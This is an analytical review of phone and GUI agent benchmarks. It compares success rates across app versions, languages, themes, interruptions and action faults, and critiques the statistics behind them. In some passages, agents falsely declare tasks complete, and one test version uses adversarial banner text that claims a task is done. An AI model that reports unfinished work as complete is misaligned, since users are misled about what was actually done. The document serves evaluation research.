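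Task length doesn't explain the difference. On tasks of fewer than eight steps, UI-TARS-1.5-7B still fell from 65.3% to 46.2% on the less common apps. Those apps have their own tasks, so the comparison isn't paired, and some of the tasks may be harder in ways that a step count misses. But a 19-point loss on short tasks is a reason to doubt that performance in a popular video app carries over to a small clinic's app.

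Agents don't always score far lower on live apps with Chinese screens than on AndroidWorld. *MobileBench-OL* gives GPT-4o 30.3% on the base set, and Cheng and colleagues list it at 30.6% on AndroidWorld. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Cheng and colleagues describe as having had little specialised training on screens, scored 31.6% on the base set and 25.5% on AndroidWorld. The scaffolds may differ, and short tasks could be offsetting harder apps. Still, the comparison suggests that moving to real phones and commercial apps isn't enough by itself to make every agent's score collapse.

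The published MobileBench-OL scores, from January 2026, cover 12 older agents, none of which appears in the HyMobileWorld table. These scores are useful for comparing conditions within the benchmark, but they don't show how well newer agents would do on it.

### Possible reasons for the reversals

HyMobileWorld changes the apps, language, tasks, device and verifier all at once, so its totals can't show how much each change contributed. Other results narrow the possibilities.

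**Chinese interfaces.** The Hy Vision Team also tested grounding separately by asking models to locate 3,030 targets on screenshots from Chinese phones. UI-Venus found 81.8% of them and HyMobileAgent found 93.1%, although both had scored 96.2% on ScreenSpot V2, a public grounding test. If a task required finding ten such targets and any miss made it fail, UI-Venus would complete 13% of tasks and HyMobileAgent 49%, close to their actual scores.

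The same calculation underestimates GPT-5.4-Pro. It found 84.1% of the targets, which would predict a success rate of 18%, but it completed 40.7% of the tasks. Weak grounding on Chinese screens may well have hurt UI-Venus, but GPT-5.4-Pro did four times as well with only slightly better grounding. It may have been better at planning, or at noticing a wrong tap and recovering.

Even the grounding results don't isolate the effect of language, because Chinese apps also differ in layout and icons. Isolating it would require testing the same app in both languages.

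UI-Venus scored 17.1% on MobileWorld, which runs open-source apps on an emulator. If that figure belongs to the larger version of the model, it is about 60 points below that version's AndroidWorld score, compared with a 68-point drop from AndroidWorld to HyMobileWorld. In that case, longer tasks that cross between apps can cause a drop of about this size without physical phones or commercial apps.

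It is less clear whether they did so on HyMobileWorld, since the results don't include step counts or separate scores for the three kinds of task. Tasks that cross between apps can't be the whole explanation, because even if all of UI-Venus's successes came from the 50 tasks in ordinary apps, it would have completed only 29% of those.

The Hy Vision Team reports that physical phones in its training pool showed visible lag and unstable responses that emulators rarely produce. It didn't also run the HyMobileWorld tasks on an emulator, so we don't know how much these faults hurt performance. They would change the ranking only if they hurt the specialised agents more than the general models.

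**Tuning to AndroidWorld.** The last stage of HyMobileAgent's training, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes, used about 500 AndroidWorld environments. The model then lost more points on HyMobileWorld than any general model did, even though it had also trained on Chinese apps. Tuning to AndroidWorld would explain this, but the evidence is weak because nobody tested a version trained without those environments.

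Cheng and colleagues come closer to testing this explanation. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data as the model described earlier, which raised its score by 26 points on AndroidWorld and 7 on MobileWorld. The score roughly doubled on both, so the larger gain in points doesn't prove that the agent learned something specific to AndroidWorld.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for training instructions that resembled the benchmark's tasks. Only 3.5% were close matches by their measure of semantic similarity. Removing the most similar 10% barely lowered the AndroidWorld score, but removing the most similar 40% lowered it clearly more than removing a random 40%. They conclude that their agent learned the apps' main functions rather than memorising test tasks. That is a reasonable reading, but an agent that knows how AndroidWorld's recipe manager works loses that advantage in other apps.

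**Different test conditions.** The AndroidWorld scores for UI-Venus and MAI-UI are identical to published ones, so the Hy Vision Team probably copied them. If so, the comparison is between a score from the developer's preferred set-up and one from a rival's set-up. An agent could look less capable than it is if its model doesn't work well with the new scaffold.

The re-runs described earlier limit how large this effect can be for MAI-UI, because even the lowest result, 51.7% in Docker, is 39 points above its HyMobileWorld score. No comparable re-run exists for the larger UI-Venus. Rankings agreed closely when Gu and colleagues tested seven systems under one protocol, which is another reason to suspect that mixed sources account for some of the disorder.

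The Hy Vision Team built both HyMobileAgent and the HyMobileWorld benchmark, so the choice of tasks may favor its own agent even though the grading was blind. HyMobileAgent's training instructions came from 68 popular Android apps and 45 WeChat mini-programs, and the evaluation section doesn't report how many of them also appear in HyMobileWorld. The team also fed errors found during evaluation back into its grounding data, without specifying which evaluations it used. HyMobileAgent's 42.0% is therefore best read as a score on apps and tasks similar to those it was trained on, and its 32-point lead over UI-Venus as partly a result of that similarity.

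Three outside general models also beat UI-Venus and MAI-UI by 28 points or more, which home advantage doesn't explain. A similar split appears on MobileWorld, which a different group built. Seed-1.8 and MAI-UI-8B both have published AndroidWorld scores of 70.7%, but their published MobileWorld scores are 52.1% and 27.5%. Both sets of results suggest that an AndroidWorld score near 70% is stronger evidence of wider ability for a large general model than for a small specialised one. In most of these comparisons the general models are also larger, so the results can't show whether size or specialisation matters. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a larger specialised agent, did fairly well on MobileWorld, scoring 43.2%.

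### Obstacles to testing in commercial apps

Commercial apps are hard to test on, so few benchmarks use them. An agent can't create a bank account for each run, and placing 150 real dinner orders would be expensive. MobileWorld avoids these problems by replacing the apps, while MobileBench-OL keeps them and restricts what the agent does.

| Obstacle | MobileWorld | MobileBench-OL |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | The developers run the services themselves | Phones stay logged in to real, verified accounts |
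| Payments | Purchases happen in a substitute shop | Tasks with orders stop before the agent submits them |
| Updates | App versions are fixed | The researchers list the versions they used |
| Personal and regional content | Every run has the same contacts, messages and files | Content comes from live Chinese services |
| Lasting changes | A snapshot restores the whole phone | An agent reverses the changes through the app |

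Restoring a snapshot is the cleaner way to reset a phone, but it can't undo changes on a company's servers. MobileBench-OL therefore gives an agent 255 clean-up tasks after each round, with detailed instructions for things such as turning off a large-text mode or emptying a shopping basket. Human checkers found that about one in twenty clean-ups had failed. A failed clean-up can make the next test easier or harder, for instance by leaving a delivery address filled in.

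Some actions cannot be undone. For example, a user can check in to an app for a reward only once a day, so a second agent tested that day would find the button already used. *MobileBench-OL* therefore also accepts a screen that shows the day's check-in as complete. This keeps the task usable but lets an agent pass without checking in.

Ending a test before the agent places an order is safer, but it leaves out the riskiest step. One delivery task requires the agent to enter two addresses, two names and two phone numbers, check the price, and stop on the page before submitting the order. This can reveal a wrong address, but not whether the agent would confirm an unexpected fee or place the order twice after a slow response.

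Updating the apps in MobileBench-OL to their latest versions two months after the benchmark was built changed agents' scores by no more than 5%. MobileBench-OL suggests using current versions to compare two agents on the same day, and the original versions to reproduce published results. However, even the original versions show whatever videos, prices and search results the live service currently sends.

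The Hy Vision Team ran into the same obstacles in training. Its software filtered out instructions that required a login or financial verification, and discarded runs interrupted by forced updates or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. For the final stage of training, the team kept only 30 real apps, because text-message codes and identity checks made the others too hard to reset, and added 34 imitation apps to widen the range. The finished agent has an action for handing control back to the user at a login or payment screen. The team doesn't explain in the evaluation section how HyMobileWorld resets its phones or where its purchase tasks end, so the 42.0% result doesn't show what share of purchases the agent would complete on its own.

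## The same tasks in apps that look and read differently

Unlike HyMobileWorld, OpenApps, a set of test apps built at Meta, keeps the tasks the same and changes one feature of the apps at a time. Ullrich and colleagues found that some agents succeeded less than half as often when the apps switched to a dark theme or to German, while other agents' results barely changed.

### How OpenApps tests an agent

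OpenApps has six small apps that run in a web browser: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor. Text files set their colours, fonts, wording and starting data, so researchers can create a new version by editing a file.

Ullrich and colleagues tested eight versions of the apps. One is the default, and three change the appearance with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, or a hard-to-read script font. The other four change the content with German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Each change applies to all six apps at once, while the user's request stays the same.

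The fifteen tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list or saving a town on the map, need only a few steps each. Ullrich and colleagues ran each task with three random seeds and made more than 10,000 runs. They count seven agents, but their main results cover six models. They also tested GPT-4o without the accessibility tree, which may be the seventh agent.

A run succeeds only if the complete state of the apps exactly matches the target state. For the milk task, the target is the original to-do list plus one new item, with everything else unchanged. An agent that adds milk twice or deletes another item fails. The verifier checks the apps' data, not the screen, so a dark theme doesn't affect the check. Differences in results between versions must therefore come from the agents' behaviour or from chance.

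### Success rates in the eight versions

The most striking result is for Kimi-VL, a small open model. Its average success rate was 63% in the version of the apps where it did best and 4% in the version where it did worst. Those averages exclude tasks it never solved in any version. Across all fifteen tasks, the rates were 29% and 2%. Excluding the unsolved tasks roughly doubles the gap in percentage points, but either way the success rate is more than 90% lower in the worst version than in the best.

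The table gives average success rates over all fifteen tasks, in percent.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78 | 75 | 41 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| Dark theme | 81 | 69 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Black and white | 82 | 77 | 42 | 29 | 5 | 4 |
| Script font | 84 | 76 | 43 | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| German text | 79 | 82 | 42 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
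| Long descriptions | 82 | 78 | 19 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Misleading descriptions | 79 | 75 | 23 | 7 | 23 | 0 |
| Adversarial text | 81 | 75 | 23 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The same change can help one model and hurt another. German text lowered Kimi-VL's score from 21% to 2% but did not change UI-TARS's score, and Claude got its highest score with German text. Misleading descriptions lowered UI-TARS's score by 18 points and Kimi-VL's by 14, but nearly tripled Qwen2.5-VL's. A developer therefore can't use the effect of German text on one agent to adjust another agent's score.

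GPT-4o's and Claude's scores vary much less than those of the smaller models. GPT-4o's scores span only 6 points, which could plausibly be chance, and its default score is its lowest. The default version predicted average success in the other versions fairly well for these two agents but poorly for UI-TARS and Kimi-VL. Users could not have told from those two models' default scores which change to avoid.

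Individual tasks appear far less stable, even for the strong models. Ullrich and colleagues highlight a messaging task in which the agent must forward Bob's latest message to Charlie. GPT-4o succeeded in 42.9% of runs with the script font and in none with German text or any of the altered descriptions. They say Claude's success rate ranged from 20% to 75%, but their full breakdown also lists 100% with long descriptions.

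These ranges are weak evidence. Some appear to come from only four or five runs, so Claude's 75% and 20% could be three successes out of four and one out of five. Comparing only the best and worst of eight versions also exaggerates the difference. If an agent had a constant 50% chance of success and tried a task four times in each of eight versions, the gap between its best and worst versions would average about 68 percentage points. Ullrich and colleagues also selected this task because it varied most for these two models.

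### Dark theme and screen resolution

The drop in UI-TARS's performance in the dark theme is harder to attribute to chance. Its average score fell from 41% to 5%, and on one task, removing a saved place from the map, it fell from 93% to zero. In a separate experiment with a different selection of tasks, it scored 67% in the default version and zero in the dark theme.

UI-TARS receives only screenshots, whereas the other models in the main results also receive the accessibility tree, which colour changes don't affect. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast may be the cause, but their test of UI-TARS at three screen resolutions complicates that explanation.

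| Resolution (pixels) | Default theme (%) | Dark theme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69 | 6 |
| 1280 × 720 | 63 | 61 |
| 480 × 320 | 48 | 47 |

These averages are higher than those in the main results, probably because they exclude tasks that UI-TARS never solved. The dark theme made almost no difference at the two lower resolutions, and the colours are the same at every resolution, so low contrast can't be the whole cause.

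In the default, black-and-white and script-font versions, UI-TARS did best at the highest resolution. A developer who tested only those versions would choose 1920 × 1080 and gain about 6 points over the middle resolution. Users with a dark theme would then get a success rate of 6%, compared with 61% at a lower resolution. Testing each setting separately would miss this drop, because neither the dark theme nor the high resolution does much harm on its own.

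### Loops, invalid actions and wrong apps

Ullrich and colleagues also recorded what the agents did when they failed. The agents often got stuck in loops, repeating the same action or sequence of actions, such as clicking one button. Failed runs averaged 1.5 loops, compared with 0.2 in successful runs. For UI-TARS, the average number of loops nearly doubled in the dark theme, where it also opened an app unrelated to the task in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default version.

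Invalid actions, meaning commands that the test software can't carry out, follow a different pattern. UI-TARS made about 2.1 per run in the default version and 2.6 with adversarial text, but only 0.7 in the dark theme, where it failed most. One of its most frequent invalid actions was a command to declare the task finished, which OpenApps doesn't have. A stuck agent has less reason to declare the task finished, which may explain the low count in the dark theme. So for UI-TARS, the number of invalid actions partly measures how well the model fits the scaffold, and a lower number isn't necessarily better.

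Opening the wrong app doesn't always lead to failure. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 3% of default runs, 36% of runs with misleading descriptions and 40% of runs with long ones, yet it completed more tasks with either type of description than in the default version. Part of the reason is a task that only asks the agent to open a page, which is excluded from the wrong-app count. With misleading descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on that task rose from 6% to 100%, which accounts for about 6 of the 15 percentage points it gained overall.

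### Deviation within and across versions

Ullrich and colleagues argue that testing in a single version of an app overestimates reliability. They score each run of a task 1 for success or 0 for failure, then compare the standard deviation of the scores within one version of the app with the standard deviation after pooling the runs from every version. The pooled deviation was consistently larger, and more than twice as large for Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS. They reached similar conclusions using the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the scores from their mean.

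The conclusion may well be right, but finding a larger overall deviation is not in itself evidence for it. Suppose there are *K* versions with equal numbers of runs, the success rate in version *v* is *p_v*, and the average of those rates is *p̄*. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*K*) Σ *p_v*(1 − *p_v*) + (1/*K*) Σ (*p_v* − *p̄*)²

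The left side is the pooled variance. The first term on the right is the average variance within versions, and the last is the variance between the versions' success rates. The last term is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the pooled variance is at least as large as the average variance within versions. This would hold even for an agent that ignored the app's appearance. A single version can still have a larger deviation than the pool, for example if the agent succeeds half the time on that version and always succeeds on the others.

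The relevant evidence is the size of the difference in success rates between versions of an app. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time in one version and 20% in another. The variance within each version is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. Pooling equal numbers of runs from each gives a success rate of 50%, a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between versions accounts for the remaining 0.09 of the variance. The overall standard deviation is only a quarter larger than the standard deviation within versions, but a user who moved from the first version to the second would see the success rate fall by 60 percentage points.

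A doubling is therefore a large effect. If the overall standard deviation is twice the typical standard deviation within versions, differences between versions account for three-quarters of the pooled variance. With two versions, that would require success rates of about 93% and 7%. UI-TARS had a similar split when removing a saved place from the map. It succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs in four versions and 0% to 20% in the other four, and differences between versions account for about 89% of the pooled variance.

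Some of the variance between versions is also due to chance. If an agent's true success rate were 50% on every version, its observed rates over three runs per version would still have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the app, researchers need to subtract this chance variance, as D'Oro and colleagues did for DigiWorld.

An agent can fail every task and still have low deviation. In another experiment, Ullrich and colleagues tested three to-do tasks with popular fonts, colours and languages. GPT-4o scored 100% in all ten versions with the accessibility tree and 0% in all ten without it, so its deviation was zero in both cases. A user would learn more from each version's success rate and margin of error than from either deviation.

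### Limits of the OpenApps results

Because the tasks are simple, the effect of a changed app is easier to see, but the results don't show how that effect grows over a longer task. Ullrich and colleagues also wrote ten tasks that involve several apps, such as finding an event, messaging its title to a friend and adding a related item to the to-do list. GPT-4o completed at least one part in 67% of runs but scored 22% overall. The researchers report these results only for the default version, so the low score reflects difficulty, not sensitivity to change. AndroidReality uses the longer tasks of AndroidWorld and includes changed displays among its disturbances.

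None of the six models duplicated a calendar event in the default version, so their scores on that task could not fall when the app changed. LLaVA-1.6 failed nearly every task, so its small drops are weak evidence of robustness.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current agents. The eight versions also don't represent the apps people use. Averaging across them gives German text and a script font equal weight, but a user in Berlin may see German every day and never choose a script font.

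### Randomised phone settings in B-MoCA

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test, made similar changes to whole phones. Its 45 configurations of emulated Android devices differ in icon positions, icon and text size, wallpaper, language and device type. The paper compared three models on 131 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, in three of these configurations.

| Configuration | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Llama-3-70B (%) |
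|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with all the apps on the home screen | 55.7 | 39.7 | 36.9 |
| Different icon positions and sizes | 48.9 | 31.3 | 19.3 |
| Different icons, sizes, wallpaper and language | 42.8 | 25.5 | 16.8 |

The three models kept the same ranking, but the weaker ones lost more. From the first configuration to the last, the relative drop was 23% for GPT-4o, 36% for Gemini and 54% for Llama-3. These agents read only a text description of the screen, so the wallpaper couldn't have affected them directly.

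When Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time for GPT-4o, moving the icons hurt its performance the most. Larger icons and text hurt it more than smaller ones, and the agent handled a change of language fairly well, especially to French. If the Wikipedia icon wasn't on the home screen, GPT-4o sometimes tapped Walmart instead of looking through the full list of apps.

Moving an icon off the home screen adds steps to the task as well as changing how the phone looks. The limit for opening an app is four steps, so a wrong tap and the swipe needed to find the app list use up half of them. This may help explain why GPT-4o lost 13 points here but showed no clear loss in any version of OpenApps, where the layout stayed the same.

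Lee and colleagues also trained small agents on human demonstrations. One agent, which selected actions from screenshots, succeeded more than 90% of the time in the configurations it had trained on and less than 60% in new ones. Its success rate on a language-settings task rose from 23% to 53% when they increased the number of training configurations from 7 to 35.

### Newer models in VenusBench-Mobile

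*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under similar changes. It used five versions of each of 20 phone tasks: the original, one with Chinese instructions, one with reworded English instructions, one in a dark theme, and one on a tablet held sideways. All nine agents worked from screenshots alone. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, planned the steps, and UI-Venus-72B located the targets on the screen.

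| Condition | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) | MAI-UI-8B (%) | Average of nine agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 40 | 25 | 19.4 |
| Chinese instructions | 35 | 15 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Reworded instructions | 25 | 35 | 30 | 20.0 |
| Dark theme | 35 | 30 | 30 | 19.4 |
| Tablet | 30 | 20 | 15 | 11.1 |
| Success in all five | 15 | 5 | 0 | 2.8 |

On average, only the tablet made a clear difference. Seven of the nine agents did worse on it and none did better. The dark theme left the average unchanged, so the collapse of UI-TARS on OpenApps doesn't seem typical of agents that rely on screenshots.

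Each task is worth 5 percentage points, so individual results are uncertain. GPT-5.1's fall from 40% to 15% with Chinese instructions means it completed three tasks instead of eight. Even if it lost five tasks and gained none, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 6% of the time, according to an exact McNemar's test.

Only the instructions were in Chinese, so the fall also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 struggles with Chinese apps. OpenApps translates the apps but not the request, while B-MoCA changes the phone's language setting. An agent could handle one of these changes and fail another.

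The last row gives the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five conditions, which can't exceed its success rate in the worst one. Gong and colleagues emphasise this row and treat its near-zero values as evidence that small changes are often enough to break current agents, but these agents failed most of the tasks even in their original form. Gemini completed five tasks (25%) in its worst condition, and it completed three of those five in every condition.

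Random variation between runs lowers this measure as well. An agent with an 80% chance of success in every condition would pass all five only 33% of the time if its runs were independent, even though none of the changes affected it. It would be fairer to compare this measure with the share of tasks that the same agent completes five times out of five in the original condition.

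## Interruptions, changed displays and failed taps

A phone in ordinary use also shows adverts and permission requests, and sometimes misses a tap. Liu and colleagues added disturbances like these to AndroidWorld's 116 tasks to make AndroidReality. With one disturbance per task, the success rates of six agents from the GUI-Owl family fell by 13 to 25 percentage points.

### Where the disturbances come in

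Liu and colleagues put a layer of software between the agent and the emulator. Normally, the agent takes an action *a* while the phone is in state *s*, the phone moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent sees the result. If *T* stands for the way the phone and its apps respond, the clean step is:

*s′* ∼ *T*(*s*, *a*)

The symbol ∼ allows for chance, since the same tap can lead to different screens. With the added layer, the step becomes:

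*s′* ∼ *T̃*(*s*, *φ_A*(*a*)) and *o′* = *φ_S*(*s′*)

Here *φ_A* changes the action before it reaches the phone, for example by discarding a tap. *T̃* changes the phone's response, so opening the calendar might first bring up an advert. *φ_S* changes *o′*, the agent's view of the new state, for example by enlarging the text. Each run uses only one of these changes. The user's request and the verifier stay the same.

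| Class | Disturbances |
|---|---|
| Display changes (8) | Two smaller display scales, larger text, smaller text, dark theme, landscape orientation, another date format, placeholders for content that is still loading |
| Action faults (6) | Delayed actions, lost actions, a loading screen, a frozen screen, an app that hangs and needs a restart, a sudden return to the home screen |
| Interruptions (10) | Permission request, security pop-up, consent notice, full-screen advert, trial offer, rating request, message notification, delivery notification, app update, system update |

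These classes overlap more on a phone than they do in the formula. For example, turning the phone sideways changes what the agent sees and also moves the buttons, so a tap at the old position does something else.

Each task has one disturbance, which is the same for every agent. The published percentages imply 44 tasks with display changes, 28 with action faults and 44 with interruptions. Every agent attempted each task once in each condition, with a limit of 20 times the number of steps a person needs. That is about ten times AndroidWorld's usual allowance, so an agent doesn't fail just because closing an advert takes an extra step.

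### Scores with and without disturbances

| Agent | Clean (%) | Disturbed (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7 | 43.1 | 24.6 | 36 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 | 35 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8 | 48.3 | 15.5 | 24 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9 | 37.1 | 19.8 | 35 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7 | 26.3 | 22.4 | 46 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1 | 29.7 | 13.4 | 31 |

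Chance is unlikely to explain drops of this size, even though each condition was run only once. GUI-Owl-7B fell from 74 successes in the clean run to 56 in the other. McNemar's test would find that difference insignificant only if those 56 included at least 34 of the 42 tasks the agent failed in the clean run.

The ranking is less certain. GUI-Owl-7B was third in the clean condition and first in the disturbed one, where it beat the much larger GUI-Owl-1.5-32B by six tasks, a lead that a second run could reverse. In their breakdown for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, Liu and colleagues count a disturbed run as a failure if it was skipped or returned no result, so faults in the test software may account for some of that model's drop.

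Liu and colleagues tested two more agents, UI-TARS-7B-SFT and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and report that every agent lost between 13 and 36 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost the most, falling from 64.2% to about 27.6%, but they ran it only in the disturbed condition and took its clean score from its developers.

Other researchers got much lower clean scores for the same model. In Lim and colleagues' two AndroidWorld runs, it completed 28 and 25 of the 116 tasks. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a study of how agents handle verification puzzles, reports 23. In AndroidReality, with the disturbances, it completed 32. *UI-Mem* (2026), which trains phone agents to reuse past experience, lists 64.2% for UI-TARS-1.5 and 30.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, as if they were separate models, so the copied score probably belongs to a different version.

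The 36-point drop can't be used as a measure of robustness, and the true drop could be close to zero. The 33% clean score for UI-TARS-7B-SFT is also copied. The model's results in the three classes add up to 30 successes, or 25.9%, which is a drop of 7 points rather than the claimed minimum of 13. The GUI-Owl comparison is more reliable because the same team ran both conditions. Lim and colleagues also got a clean score of 60% to 61% for GUI-Owl-7B, close to the 63.8% in the table.

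### Which disturbances did the most harm

Liu and colleagues conclude that display changes hurt agents most and action faults hurt them least, but two of their agents don't fit that pattern.

| Class | GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, clean to disturbed (%) | Drop (points) | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, clean to disturbed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display changes | 54.5 to 29.5 | 25.0 | 56.8 to 43.2 | 13.6 |
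| Action faults | 42.9 to 30.4 | 12.5 | 50.0 to 30.4 | 19.6 |
| Interruptions | 31.8 to 29.5 | 2.3 | 61.4 to 35.2 | 26.1 |

For the 8B agent, display changes did the least harm, while for the 4B agent, action faults did more harm than interruptions. Each class of disturbance has its own tasks, so differences between classes may come from the tasks as well as the disturbances.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 4B agent's small loss from interruptions to its low clean score, which left it few successes to lose. That can't fully explain the result, because the agent also lost a smaller share of its successes on those tasks, 7% compared with 43% for the 8B agent. But the 4B agent had only 14 clean successes, so its figure could easily be luck.

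Three disturbances lowered the scores of all six GUI-Owl agents. Message notifications cut average success from 73% to 13%, a compact display cut it from 59% to 13%, and a frozen screen cut it from 69% to 47%. Judging by the percentages, probably only about five tasks had message notifications and eight had the compact display. Picking the worst of 24 disturbances after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate their effect. Still, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B passed every notification task without the notifications and none with them.

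A dark theme was among the most damaging changes for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, but the 8B agent did better with it than without it. Both agents did much worse in landscape orientation. The agents tested by Gong and colleagues also did worse on a tablet in landscape orientation, but on average they did no worse in a dark theme.

### Four ways the agents failed

Liu and colleagues read the failed runs and identified four patterns that they say account for most of the failures caused by disturbances. They don't report how many failures fit each pattern. The four examples below come from GUI-Owl-7B.

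**Repeating an old position.** The task is to move an X to the bottom-right cell of a grid using four on-screen buttons. The agent correctly chooses the Right button, but the layout has changed, so its tap misses and the X doesn't move. The agent keeps tapping the same spot until it runs out of steps.

**Missing a failed action.** The agent is asked to save a phone number for a new contact named Hugo Pereira. It fills in his first and last names, but smaller text has moved the fields, so it types the number into the Company field. It doesn't notice and saves the contact without a phone number. Liu and colleagues associate this pattern with action faults, but here a display change caused it.

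An agent can fail by engaging with an interruption instead of dismissing it. In one example, the agent has to delete three recipes, but a security pop-up prompts it to verify the action. It taps Continue instead of Cancel, reads a risk summary and ticks boxes on three pages of a made-up security check. It never reaches the recipe app. Nobody designed this pop-up to steal anything, unlike hostile content an attacker might place in an app.

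An agent can handle an interruption correctly and then lose track of its original goal. For example, an agent is working on a task to turn the screen brightness up to maximum when a message notification appears. It dismisses the notification correctly and ends up on the home screen, then declares the task complete without having touched the brightness slider.

Display changes added an average of 4 steps per run for the 4B agent and 7 for the 8B agent, as one would expect if the agents repeated taps. Action faults barely changed the number of steps. Liu and colleagues say agents usually recover from a lost tap by trying again, but retries alone would make runs longer. Other runs may have offset those extra steps by ending early, because the agent wrongly believed that an action had worked.

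### Checking the screen before each action

All four patterns involve an agent that carries on without checking whether the screen matches its plan. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a method called Test-Time Introspective Recovery, which adds such a check without retraining the model. It works as follows:

1. Before each action, the model looks at the current screenshot and its recent actions. It answers four questions: whether it is repeating a failed attempt, whether its last action had the intended effect, whether something unrelated is covering the screen, and whether the screen still belongs to the task.
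2. An ordinary program also checks for loops by looking for several consecutive steps with the same action, summary and reasoning. The main description sets the threshold at three steps and the appendix at five.
3. If either check finds a problem, the same model receives a special prompt for that problem. For a loop or a failed action, it must try another target or route. For an interruption, it must close or decline it without following its instructions. If it has lost the task, it must return to the right app or screen.
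4. The agent resumes the task once the problem is gone or the recovery attempt has used up its allowance of steps.

In the contact example, the check shows that the number isn't in the Phone field, so the model clears the Company field and enters the number under Phone before saving.

With this method, GUI-Owl-7B's failures fell from 60 to 50 in the disturbed condition, raising its success rate from 48.3% to 56.9%. In the clean condition, failures fell from 44 to 35 and success rose from 62.1% to 69.8%. The gap between the two success rates barely changed, from 13.8 points to 12.9. The method made the agent better at AndroidWorld in general, but there is little sign that it made the agent less sensitive to disturbances.

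Even that small narrowing is uncertain. The main results imply 42 clean failures for this agent, but the recovery test starts from 44. This two-task discrepancy is larger than the one-task change in the gap, and starting from 42 would make the original gap 15.5 points. The researchers also designed the four questions after studying failures on the same tasks. Because the method calls the model an extra time before every action, a fair comparison would give the original agent a similar amount of extra computation.

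Lim and colleagues found much the same thing when they tested recovery directly. They took 80 runs in which an agent had made a mistake, restored the phone to just after that mistake, and had another agent take over. With a simple prompt, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 40.0% of the tasks from a clean start and 27.5% after the mistake, a gap of 12.5 points. Inside the MobileRun scaffold, which reviews its progress and revises its plan, the same model completed 78.8% and 67.5%, a gap of 11.3 points.

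Some newer models lost little or nothing in this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 55.0% to 50.0%, Gemini Flash 3.8 from 51.3% to 53.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 38.8% to 45.0%, while GUI-Owl-7B fell from 46.3% to 30.0%. An agent that takes over partway benefits from the steps already completed, which may explain the gains. These results are a reason not to assume that the GUI-Owl losses apply to newer models, though they don't show how those models would cope with adverts or lost taps.

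### From recorded screens to live interruptions

Before these live tests, *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on recordings. Volunteers used familiar websites and Windows programs while software saved their screens and clicks. The resulting 5,318 tasks include 200 with abnormal situations such as login pages, adverts, cookie notices and lost connections. An agent passes a task only if every action and position matches the recording. In some cases, the correct action is to wait or ask a person for help.

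UI-TARS-1.5-7B passed 21.6% of the normal tasks and 4.7% of the abnormal ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the drop may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The test uses recordings, so, as in other recorded tests, mistakes have no consequences. When a login page appeared on the classified-adverts site 58.com, UI-TARS clicked the link to 58.com again. Yang and colleagues say this would have caused an endless loop of redirections, but it counted only as an error in the recorded test.

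*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle interruptions in live apps. Its 152 tasks use eight commercial apps, including Amazon, Weibo and Google Maps. After each action, the software checks a text description of the screen and opens a dialog if certain words appear. The agent's response changes what happens next. For example, if the agent allows the map app Amap to use the phone's location, the phone opens the settings page and the agent has to find its way back. If the agent refuses, the app closes.

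Chen and colleagues report each agent's success rates with and without interruptions, and the share of tasks completed without interruptions that the agent also completed with them. These figures give the two counts McNemar's test requires, which are the number of tasks each agent completed only without interruptions and the number it completed only with them.

| Agent | Clean (%) | Interrupted (%) | Tasks lost | Tasks gained | McNemar's statistic |
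|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 | 68.4 | 32 | 14 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 60.5 | 35 | 22 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 46.1 | 49 | 14 | 19.4 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 | 27.0 | 55 | 5 | 41.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7 | 39.5 | 40 | 23 | 4.6 |

Chen and colleagues describe the decline as significant for all five agents, but GPT-4o's statistic is below the usual threshold of 3.84. UI-TARS failed 40 tasks with interruptions that it had passed without them, but it also passed 23 that it had failed. The interruptions are unlikely to have helped that often, so many of the 40 losses were probably ordinary variation between runs too. This variation also affects the share of uninterrupted successes that an agent repeats when interrupted, so that share doesn't measure robustness alone. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would repeat only about half of its successes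 even without interruptions.

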